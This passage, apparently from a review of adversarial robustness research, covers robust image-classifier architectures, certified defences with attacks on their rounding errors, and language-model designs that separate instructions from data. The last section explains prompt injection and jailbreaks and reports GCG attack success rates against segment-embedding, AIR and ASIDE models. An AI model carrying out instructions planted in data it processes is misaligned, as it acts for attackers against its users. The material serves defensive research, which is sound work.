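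To compare networks of similar size, they doubled the width of their best design. The resulting network, WRN-34-R, has 68.1 million weights, and the standard WideResNet-34-12 has 66.5 million. WRN-34-R's accuracy under AutoAttack was higher by 0.60 to 1.63 points on CIFAR-10 across four training methods, and by 0.38 to 1.71 points on CIFAR-100 across three.

However, networks with the same number of weights can need different amounts of computation. Huang, Lu and colleagues count 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for the WideResNet-34-12. When they retrained the networks with TRADES, WRN-34-R led the WideResNet-34-12 by 1.26 points. It led by 0.60 points over a WideResNet-46-14, which needs 18.6 billion operations but has about twice as many weights as WRN-34-R.

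### Block design

Huang, Lu and colleagues then redesigned the blocks, training more than 1,200 networks in all. They replaced the usual WideResNet block, which has two 3 by 3 convolutions, with a bottleneck block that narrows the features with a 1 by 1 convolution, applies a 3 by 3 convolution, and widens the features again. They split the middle convolution into parallel groups, and split each group into a chain of parts in which each part also receives the previous part's output. They also added squeeze-and-excitation, which averages each channel over the image and uses the averages to rescale the channels.

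In the largest network, these changes raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 54.52% to 57.78%. The chain contributed the most, 1.41 points. The researchers also made the networks deeper and narrower, up to the point where robustness began to fall quickly. The combined design, RobustResNet, had the following results on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, averaged over three training runs.

| Operations per picture | WideResNet, AutoAttack | RobustResNet, AutoAttack | Weights in millions, old and new |
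|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 billion | 51.66% | 54.42% | 36.5 and 19.2 |
| About 10 billion | 51.97% | 55.49% | 66.5 and 39.0 |
| About 19 billion | 52.63% | 55.84% | 128 and 75.9 |
| About 39 billion | 52.80% | 56.29% | 267 and 147 |

The gains of 2.76 to 3.52 points are much larger than the variation between runs of the WideResNets, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.29. On this dataset, with no extra images, the smallest RobustResNet also beats the largest WideResNet, which has 14 times as many weights.

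### Fixed parameter counts on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 networks. When they tested individual components on ImageNet, they kept the number of weights near ResNet-50's 26 million because larger networks tend to be more robust. Three changes to the widths each raised accuracy under attack, but accuracy was lower with all three combined than with any one alone.

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trace the improvement step by step. They trained each version three times with a fast single-step method and tested it with ten-step PGD at 4/255. Accuracy under attack started at 30.59%. New depths and widths added 3.28 points, shrinking the image more gradually in the first layers added 1.03, squeeze-and-excitation added 1.53, and SiLU added 3.22. Because the training attack was weak, SiLU's gain may be smaller under standard adversarial training.

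The final networks did get standard adversarial training, and their gains under AutoAttack at 4/255 are the largest in these studies. XCiT, in the last column, is a transformer that held the ImageNet record on RobustBench before these networks did.

| Size of redesigned network | Older ResNet | Redesigned | XCiT of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million weights | 34.96% | 44.14% | 41.78% |
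| 46 million | 39.78% | 46.26% | 45.24% |
| 104 million | 42.00% | 48.94% | 47.60% |

The older network in the last row has 127 million weights, more than its replacement. The redesign gains 6.48 to 9.18 points over the old ResNets but only 1.02 to 2.36 over XCiT, so much of the improvement is catching up with newer designs. The XCiT networks also had a different training recipe, so the smaller gap doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

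The studies disagree about how squeeze-and-excitation affects robustness. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard version made networks less robust on CIFAR-10, and had to add an extra connection around it. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the compression inside the block, which they say the earlier work had tested only at a factor of 16. But in their sweep, networks did worse than the plain WideResNet only at factors above 32, so compression can't fully explain the conflict.

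### Architecture against data and scale

*Robust Principles* also applies the redesign to WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, with three amounts of synthetic training data. All figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Synthetic pictures added | Standard network | Redesigned network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

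The standard network gains 20.5 points from the top row to the bottom, more than ten times the largest gain from the redesign. Some of that gain comes from a better training recipe, since the recipe changed along with the data. The standard network still gains 5.67 points between 1 million and 50 million images.

RobustBench confirms both figures in the bottom row. The difference is 38 of the 10,000 test images, and repeated training runs of the same WideResNet can differ by nearly as much, so it is weak evidence for the new design. However, more data does not always shrink the advantage. For the smaller WideResNet-28-10, the redesign gained 3.51 points without synthetic images and 3.45 with a million. That brought a network with 37 million weights to 65.11%, level with the standard WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million.

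A conventional design, the WideResNet-94-16, has the highest known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 73.71%, now that a BPDA attack has lowered MeanSparse's accuracy below that. The same project trained a WideResNet-82-8, half as wide as the WideResNet-70-16, on 300 million synthetic images. At 71.59%, it also beats the redesigned network.

The strongest networks on ImageNet also score well above the record of 48.94% set in 2023. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, the two largest networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, both exceed 60% after training for 300 passes over the data with strong augmentation.

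Pretraining also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million weights, each adversarially fine-tuned on six small datasets with settings tuned separately. The best, a convolutional ConvNeXt pretrained with labels on the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, averaged 66% accuracy across clean, attacked and corrupted images. The top-ranked medium-sized network reached 55% and the top-ranked small one 53%. With five passes of fine-tuning instead of fifty, the best average was about 41%.

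Convolutional networks did best on all six datasets, which contradicts the common preference for attention. But the benchmark stops at 90 million weights, and the paper predicts that attention may do better at larger sizes. Together with the leaderboard results, the benchmark results suggest that data, model size and training length now matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. Block design matters less than these three, and its effect is largest in small networks and when extra data is scarce.

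### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* measures this drop for 184 models from RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related architecture. The average drop is 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 drop is 13.96 points when only exact architecture matches are counted.

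The best networks lose less clean accuracy. The standard and redesigned WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images reach 93.25% and 93.27%, about two points below the 95.34% that *VanillaBench* uses as their reference. That reference comes from a smaller WideResNet trained without the synthetic images, so the true loss may be larger. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have clean accuracies that average 5.85 points below the 99.50% of the best ordinary classifier of any design.

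The architectural changes do not add to the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. On ImageNet, the redesigned networks were 4.1 to 6.3 points more accurate on clean images than the ResNets they replaced. Larger networks also seem to lose less accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.1 points for a ResNet-50 with SiLU and by 1.9 points for EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network.

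### Stronger attacks on conventional networks

None of these gains was measured with an attack designed for the new architecture. Xie and colleagues relied mainly on PGD. Peng and colleagues used PGD and AutoAttack. Both groups led by Huang used those two and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

That is less worrying here than for the defences in earlier sections. These networks compute the same output every time, so an attacker doesn't need to average over noise. Every layer also has a usable gradient, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA. The attacker can only choose the loss, target class, step size and number of restarts, and AutoAttack already varies several of these.

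The reported gain would be too large only if AutoAttack missed more adversarial examples on the new network than on the old one. With smooth activations, any error from missed examples should instead make the reported gain too small. Smooth activations also give the attacker better gradients, so AutoAttack is more likely to miss adversarial examples on the ReLU network.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of every network in *Robust Principles* by 3.2 to 7.3 points more than 20-step PGD did, as expected if the attack is working. For the deep equilibrium models and the V1 network, PGD had been the stronger attack. The gains in *Robust Principles* also persist under AutoAttack. The redesigned WideResNet-28-10 gained 3.09 points under PGD and 3.51 under AutoAttack, whereas the A3 module's gain shrank from 9.50 points to 3.00.

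AutoAttack also seems to be near the lowest accuracy it can reach on such networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* cuts its gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and leaves out FAB, and scores rise by only about half a point. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) says that including Square Attack makes an inflated score unlikely. Square Attack is not enough by itself, since the multi-resolution network with CrossMax scored far too high under AutoAttack, which includes it. But it is a reasonable safeguard for networks built from ordinary layers.

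According to RobustBench, the original evaluation of eleven conventional networks added an attack that targets many wrong classes in turn, which lowered their accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. One of them, a WideResNet-70-16, fell from 66.58% to 66.56%. Kang and colleagues added their neural ODE layer to this same network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Adversarial examples transferred from the unmodified network lowered that to 64.20%.

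A gain of several points, like those of the RobustResNets, would probably survive the kind of drop seen in the eleven networks. RaWideResNet's gain is only 0.38 points, so a much smaller drop could erase it. Squeeze-and-excitation is the component most worth testing with a tailored attack, because it rescales whole channels, as A3 does. An attacker could hold its multipliers fixed in the backward pass and check whether accuracy falls.

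### Perturbations not used in training

A redesigned network could also be more robust only against the attack budget it was trained on. *Robust Principles* tests this by doubling the budget on ImageNet to 8/255. Under 100-step PGD, the redesigned networks still beat the older ones by 4.70 to 5.94 percentage points, with the smallest network's accuracy rising from 15.83% to 21.77%. Even the best redesigned network, however, classified only a quarter of the images correctly.

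Kinds of change that a network wasn't trained against are a harder test. The networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* were trained only against attacks that cap the change to each colour value. They were also tested on attacks that cap the total change, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot, and on snow, blur and JPEG compression. Networks that ranked high on one kind of picture tended to rank high on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8 (0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones). Some of this agreement reflects general ability, because clean pictures were one of the kinds compared. The benchmark also compares whole pretrained networks rather than isolated changes to their blocks. Peng and colleagues' attacks all used the per-value cap, so whether their gains extend to other kinds of change remains untested.

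Networks of any architecture still have trouble with images that differ more from their training data. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust ImageNet networks on their generated pictures, which they had not designed to fool those networks. The networks agreed with individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

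## Architectures that come with a proof

Certificates provide a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks can't. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and whose label is proven not to change under any perturbation within the budget. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. *LiST* (2026) uses both bounds to evaluate networks.

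Hidden gradients can't inflate certified accuracy, because the proof doesn't depend on a search for adversarial examples. A crude proof method underestimates robustness, because it fails to certify some images that are in fact robust.

For most of these networks, the attacker's change is measured in Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141. This lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 levels or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 levels each. It is much smaller than a limit of 8/255 per colour value, which allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74.

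### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

The proof rests on the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the scores can move for a given change in the picture. Suppose the attacker's change δ moves the top class's score by Δₐ and the runner-up's by Δ_b. The gap between them then shrinks by

$$\Delta_b - \Delta_a \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\delta\|$$

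The first inequality holds for any two numbers, and the second follows from the definition of L. The label can't change until the gap has closed, so no change smaller than R can succeed:

$$R = \frac{s_a - s_b}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where sₐ and s_b are the two highest scores. If L = 1 and the scores are 0.80 and 0.50, the gap is 0.30 and the certified radius is 0.212. The attacker's cheapest way to close this gap is to lower the top score by 0.15 and raise the other by 0.15. That moves the scores a distance of 0.212, and with L = 1 the picture has to move at least as far. The certificate therefore covers the budget of 36/255. It does not cover 72/255, which would need a gap of 0.40.

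*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relation between the gap and the Lipschitz constant L to certify large networks. Running the network once gives the scores, and L is the same for every picture, so a certificate takes almost no extra computation.

Computing L exactly for an ordinary network is NP-hard, and multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives a bound too large to be useful. If each of twenty layers has a constant of 2, the bound is about a million, and a gap of 10 then certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

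A large gap guarantees little robustness unless L is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, yet changing the picture by about 0.07 closes it. A network with L = 1 has a gap of only 0.34, which is enough for a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Keeping the constant at 1

Since the constants multiply, a network has L ≤ 1 if every layer has a constant of at most 1. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Dividing W by that factor would meet this condition, but W would then shrink vectors in most other directions. If each of 20 layers shrinks the difference between two pictures by 10%, only 12% of it reaches the scores. The gaps between scores become small, but the certificate must still be calculated with L = 1.

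Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and preserve every length, as a rotation or a reflection does. The activation function should preserve length too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but throws away negative values. A common replacement, MaxMin, takes the values in pairs and puts the larger one first. It turns (−3, 2) into (2, −3), where ReLU would give (0, 2).

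Cisse and colleagues started this line of work with *Parseval Networks* (2017). They added a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Brau and colleagues explain that this brings the weight matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't strictly bound the Lipschitz constant.

Later designs build the constraint into the layer. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, let training adjust a matrix V freely and compute the layer's weights from it:

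$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The result is orthogonal for any V whose columns are independent. If V is the single column (1, 2), the formula gives a matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It maps (3, 4) to (−1.4, −4.8), and both vectors have length 5. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V always gives W = −I, which leaves nothing to learn.

Making each filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal, so Lai and colleagues apply the formula separately to each frequency of the image and then transform the result back. The block reflector formula needs no iterative approximation, whereas some earlier orthogonal layers relied on approximations that can break the bound if stopped early.

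Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, moved the constraint into the optimiser, which keeps the weight matrices orthogonal as it updates them. They also dropped convolution. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped round, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. This made training efficient enough for networks with up to two billion weights.

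Transformers don't fit this scheme easily. Standard self-attention computes the weights it applies to an image from the image itself, and no finite L holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three Euclidean budgets. Cayley and AOL are earlier kinds of layer. Cayley layers are orthogonal, and AOL layers are nearly orthogonal. LiResNet is trained with a penalty on an estimate of L, and BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from block reflector layers.

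| Network | Synthetic pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL, 2022 | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet, 2024 | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
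| LipNeXt, 2026 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Better designs raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 11.8 points between 2021 and 2026. Adding four million synthetic images to BRONet's training data raised its certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. As with adversarial training, extra data now helps more than the latest change of architecture. Among the networks trained without synthetic images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower than LipNeXt's.

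On ImageNet, BRONet has a certified accuracy of 37.6% at a budget of 36/255, or 40.7% with two million synthetic images. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% without synthetic images, but it has two billion weights to BRONet's 86 million. At a budget about seven times as large (1.0), LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

### The cost in accuracy

LipNeXt's best clean accuracy on ImageNet is 57.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 77%. A network with L = 1 can't change its scores quickly as the picture changes, so it has trouble separating similar pictures from different classes. Lai and colleagues give a bound, proportional to L, on how well such a network can fit arbitrary labels. The bound implies that training can't enlarge every picture's gap indefinitely. In one of their experiments, no training picture reached a gap above 2.0, even when they gave more weight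 to a loss term that rewards large gaps.

They responded with a loss function that gives less weight to an image once its gap is large enough, leaving more of the network's limited capacity for the others. For LiResNet on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7% and clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

Some of the apparent weakness comes from the proof and not from the network. L describes the steepest change anywhere, and near a particular picture the scores may change more slowly. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a smaller BRONet with the same Euclidean budgets:

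| Budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The true robust accuracy on these test images lies within a range of about six points at the smallest perturbation budget and 22 points at the largest. It is unclear from these figures whether the proven bound is too loose or the attack is too weak.

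### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of a picture, provides certificates without restricting the layers at all. Any network f can label the copies, and the most common label is the answer of the new classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g's answer can't change within the Euclidean radius

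$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities that f gives the most common label and the runner-up on a noisy copy of the input. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, and 1.16 when p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01.

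The proof looks for the worst possible f that still has the given probabilities. In the case of two classes, that worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. Moving the picture by δ lowers its probability of giving the original label to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half, so the label keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The worst-case f is a possible classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

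VOneNet and other noisy networks also use random noise when classifying pictures, but no theorem limits how far an attacker can shift their average answer. Smoothing uses the average answer as the classifier, so the theorem applies to it directly. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also bounds a Lipschitz constant. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each class's probability gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, whatever network is inside.

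Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. If the defender accepts a failure rate of 0.1%, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

Large radii need large samples. In the best case, f gives the same label to every copy in the sample. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 copies then supports p_A ≥ 0.9931 and a radius of 2.46σ, while a sample of 100,000 copies supports 3.81σ. The radius grows by about half while the computation grows a hundredfold, and the defender must repeat the computation for every picture.

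In return, the defender can use a large ordinary network, provided it copes well with noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

At a radius of 1.0, this 2019 figure is still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. However, LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, and each takes only one run of the network.

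Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces sampling with a calculation of how the noise passes through a locally linear version of the network, and reports almost ten times faster certification and much higher certified accuracy. These figures deserve some caution because the theorem requires a true lower bound on p_A, and an error in the linear approximation could make the radius too large.

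### Changes the certificate doesn't cover

A certificate for a Euclidean radius guarantees almost nothing against an attacker who can change every colour value by up to 8/255. A certified radius of 0.212 covers a change of just under one level to every colour value, not eight. Even the largest gap that Lai and colleagues saw in training, 2.0, would certify a radius of 1.41, less than the 1.74 needed to cover 8/255.

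Lai and colleagues tested the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. It kept 68.8% accuracy with a budget of 2/255 per colour value and 21.0% at 8/255. The latter is better than the 0% of an ordinary network, but far below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained one.

Other methods do certify changes to each colour value. Interval bound propagation, for instance, tracks the range of values that every unit could take under attack. Among the networks of this kind that Lai and colleagues list for changes of up to 8/255, the most accurate on clean pictures gets 52.0% of them right. Its accuracy is 35.7% under attack, and its certified accuracy is 35.3%. The small gap between these two figures shows that the proof is tight, but the network is wrong on almost half of all clean pictures.

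A certificate also guarantees only that the network's answer is stable. If the network labels a frog as a truck, the certificate guarantees that it will keep doing so throughout the radius. Researchers know the right labels, so they can leave such pictures out of the certified accuracy count, but a user of the network doesn't know which labels are wrong.

### Rounding errors

The proofs are about real numbers, while computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, turned this difference into an attack on the certified radius itself:

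1. Find the direction in which the picture is closest to another label. For a network with ReLU this is straightforward, because the network is exactly linear in a small region around each picture.
2. Move the picture in that direction until the change is as large as the certified radius allows.
3. Try many neighbouring values that differ only in their last digits, and check whether any of them changes the label without exceeding the radius.

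Every successful attack contradicts a guarantee, so the success rate should be zero. The attack succeeded on 15.83% of the images it tried against an ordinary small network for handwritten digits, with certificates from an exact solver. Against randomized smoothing, which had a stated failure rate of 0.1%, it succeeded up to 21.11% of the time.

These rates depend on how the attacker measures the change. In the tests on neural networks, a change counted as within the radius if its computed size was within it, but the computed size also has rounding error. When Jin and colleagues repeated the test on linear classifiers of handwritten digits with a guaranteed upper limit on the true size, the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. Many of the violations are also tiny. In one example, the error in the radius is in the thirteenth decimal place, so the attacker gains almost nothing compared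 with using a change just outside the radius.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably solve the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which even a margin of 0.1 was too small. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. With three significant digits, √2 becomes the interval from 1.41 to 1.42. Dividing the gap of 0.30 by this interval gives a radius between 0.211 and 0.213, and the certifier reports 0.211. This method reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero.

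An error in L can do more damage. Many programs estimate a layer's constant by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, L is too small and every radius is too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit existing certification code. Brau and colleagues recount one demonstration in which the code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches L from above, and a computer has checked its correctness.

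Even this certifier assumed that the network itself computes without rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from it on three normally trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the standard radii found no pair of ordinary image files that refuted a certificate.

The result changes if the attacker can set the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. Mathematically, the two changes cancel almost exactly, and L stays the same. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding loses detail that the subtraction can't restore. Accuracy on handwritten digits barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 pictures at a radius of 0.3.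 For 24 of them, Murray found an adversarial example within the radius. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. Choosing the weights goes beyond a white-box attack, but it matters to anyone who certifies a network that someone else supplied.

Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius and requires a correspondingly larger gap. This lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% for the handwritten digits, and from 35.95% to 16.96% for a small CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 figure fell only to 27.52% when Murray first measured the rounding errors by running the network at higher precision. Running the network itself in 64-bit arithmetic avoided the loss. LipNeXt instead trains in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that its bound on L then depends on the precision of the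 whole calculation.

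## Language models built to separate instructions from data

Since 2024, researchers have also changed the architecture of language models to stop them from following instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text they process. Most tests of these changes use attacks that are older than the defence, a weakness they share with many tests of image classifiers.

### Prompt injection

When a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, the request is an instruction and the messages are data. If one message contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may carry it out even though the sender has no authority over the assistant, which is called a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the command arrives in outside material such as an email or a web page, and direct when a user types it to override the operator's instructions. In a jailbreak, a related attack,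 the user tries to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse.

Other kinds of software can keep commands and data apart, for example by marking regions of memory as non-executable. A standard transformer doesn't mark its input this way. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The word "delete" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Self-attention works from these embeddings and the order of the tokens, so the model has to infer from context which text to follow.

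Developers usually mark the boundaries between instructions and data with special tokens, called delimiters, and train the model to ignore commands in the data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this boundary information may fade in a long text because only a few tokens carry it, and that an attacker who learns the delimiters can exploit them.

Researchers report the attack's success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instructions. Like robust accuracy, this figure depends on how strong the attack is. These tests have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, since the attacker can write anything in the email.

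### Segment embeddings

Wu and colleagues label every token. Their method adds a second table with one learned vector for each of four sources: system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. The input for token t with source h becomes

$$x = E^{\mathrm{Tok}}[t] + E^{\mathrm{Seg}}[h]$$

The application supplies h, so every token in an email still gets the data vector even if an attacker imitates a delimiter there. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the new table adds only 16,384 weights.

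The first tests used four fixed attacks on Llama-2-13B, an openly available model. With delimiters alone and no injections in the training data, the attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average. Adding segment embeddings reduced this to 33.7%. With injections in the training data, both versions resisted almost every attack of the kind they had trained on. When the injection appeared at both the start and the end of the data instead of only at the end, the success rate was 17.1% with delimiters alone and 9.7% with segment embeddings added.

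In a larger set of 17 fixed attacks, again without injections in training, segment embeddings helped only when combined with special delimiter tokens. They reduced the attack success rate from 75.2% to 49.0% with those tokens, but left it at about 75% with ordinary text separators.

Wu and colleagues also gave the data tokens the user's label at test time, so that the label no longer separated the data from the user's tokens. For a Llama-3-8B trained without injections, the simplest attack succeeded 35.6% of the time without segment embeddings, 17.8% with them, and 23.6% with them but with the wrong label on the data. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained, and that part must come from how the model trained or from its other labels. The label on the data mattered more in a model trained on injections, where the wrong label raised the success rate from 13.0% to 23.1%, above the 16.3%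 for the model without segment embeddings.

Segment embeddings still helped against a stronger attack in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised the planted text. They lowered the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 42.8% and from 86.5% to 65.4% for two models trained without injections, but only from 34.6% to 30.3% for one trained with them. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded on at least 48 of 50 harmful requests with or without the new embeddings. Wu and colleagues had not expected the embeddings to help here, because their training data contained no jailbreaks. A jailbreak is also an imperfect test of this design, because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

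### Labels at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025) ran an independent gradient-based test in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*. They suspected that a label added only at the input loses its effect in later layers, so their own design, AIR, adds a label vector at every layer, using a separate table for each layer.

The researchers trained models with delimiters, segment embeddings or AIR in the same way. One set of models had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct responses, and the other had preference training, in which it also learns to avoid responses that follow the injected instruction. Four fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time against every model with segment embeddings or AIR.

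The researchers then used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them on the model and keeps the ones that work best. The attacker can't take a small step up the gradient, as in PGD, because tokens are discrete. The table shows GCG's success rates.

| Model | Training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | AIR |
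|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Without these defences, the rates were 77.5% for the smallest model and 99.5% for the other two. Segment embeddings therefore gave real protection against this attack, but far less than against the fixed attacks. On the smallest model, they did worse than delimiters.

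AIR did best in every row, but Kariyappa and Suh designed it themselves and did not adapt the attack to it. The attack also ran for only 50 steps against the models with supervised training and 200 against the others. The attack's loss kept improving with more steps, so the figures for AIR may well be too low.

### Rotated embeddings

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees and leave instruction tokens unchanged. The method takes the numbers in pairs:

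$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \ldots) \;\rightarrow\; (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \ldots)$$

For example, (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−1, 3, −2, 0), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights. The model needs only ordinary fine-tuning to adapt to it.

Part of the motivation for ASIDE was that the signal from segment embeddings weakens in later layers. Zverev and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With segment embeddings, the classifier was perfectly accurate at the input, but its accuracy dropped in later layers to about what it was for a standard model. With ASIDE, it stayed more accurate throughout.

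The ASIDE paper compares ASIDE with a standard design that already had delimiters and an explanatory prompt, using six models trained without any injections to isolate the effect of the architecture. On one set of fixed indirect attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, similar to the set Wu and colleagues used, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. In this second set, the rate fell by 23.8 to 38.9 percentage points for Mistral and the two Qwen models, but by only 0.6 and 2.0 points for two of the three Llama models. On direct attacks, it fell by about nine points on two benchmarks and by little or nothing on two others.

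The same experiment independently tested segment embeddings. Their average success rate on the second set was 46.2%, slightly worse than the standard design's. On Llama-2-13B, where Wu and colleagues had measured a gain of almost 16 points, the improvement was only 1.1 points. The training data and settings differed, so the original gain may depend on them.

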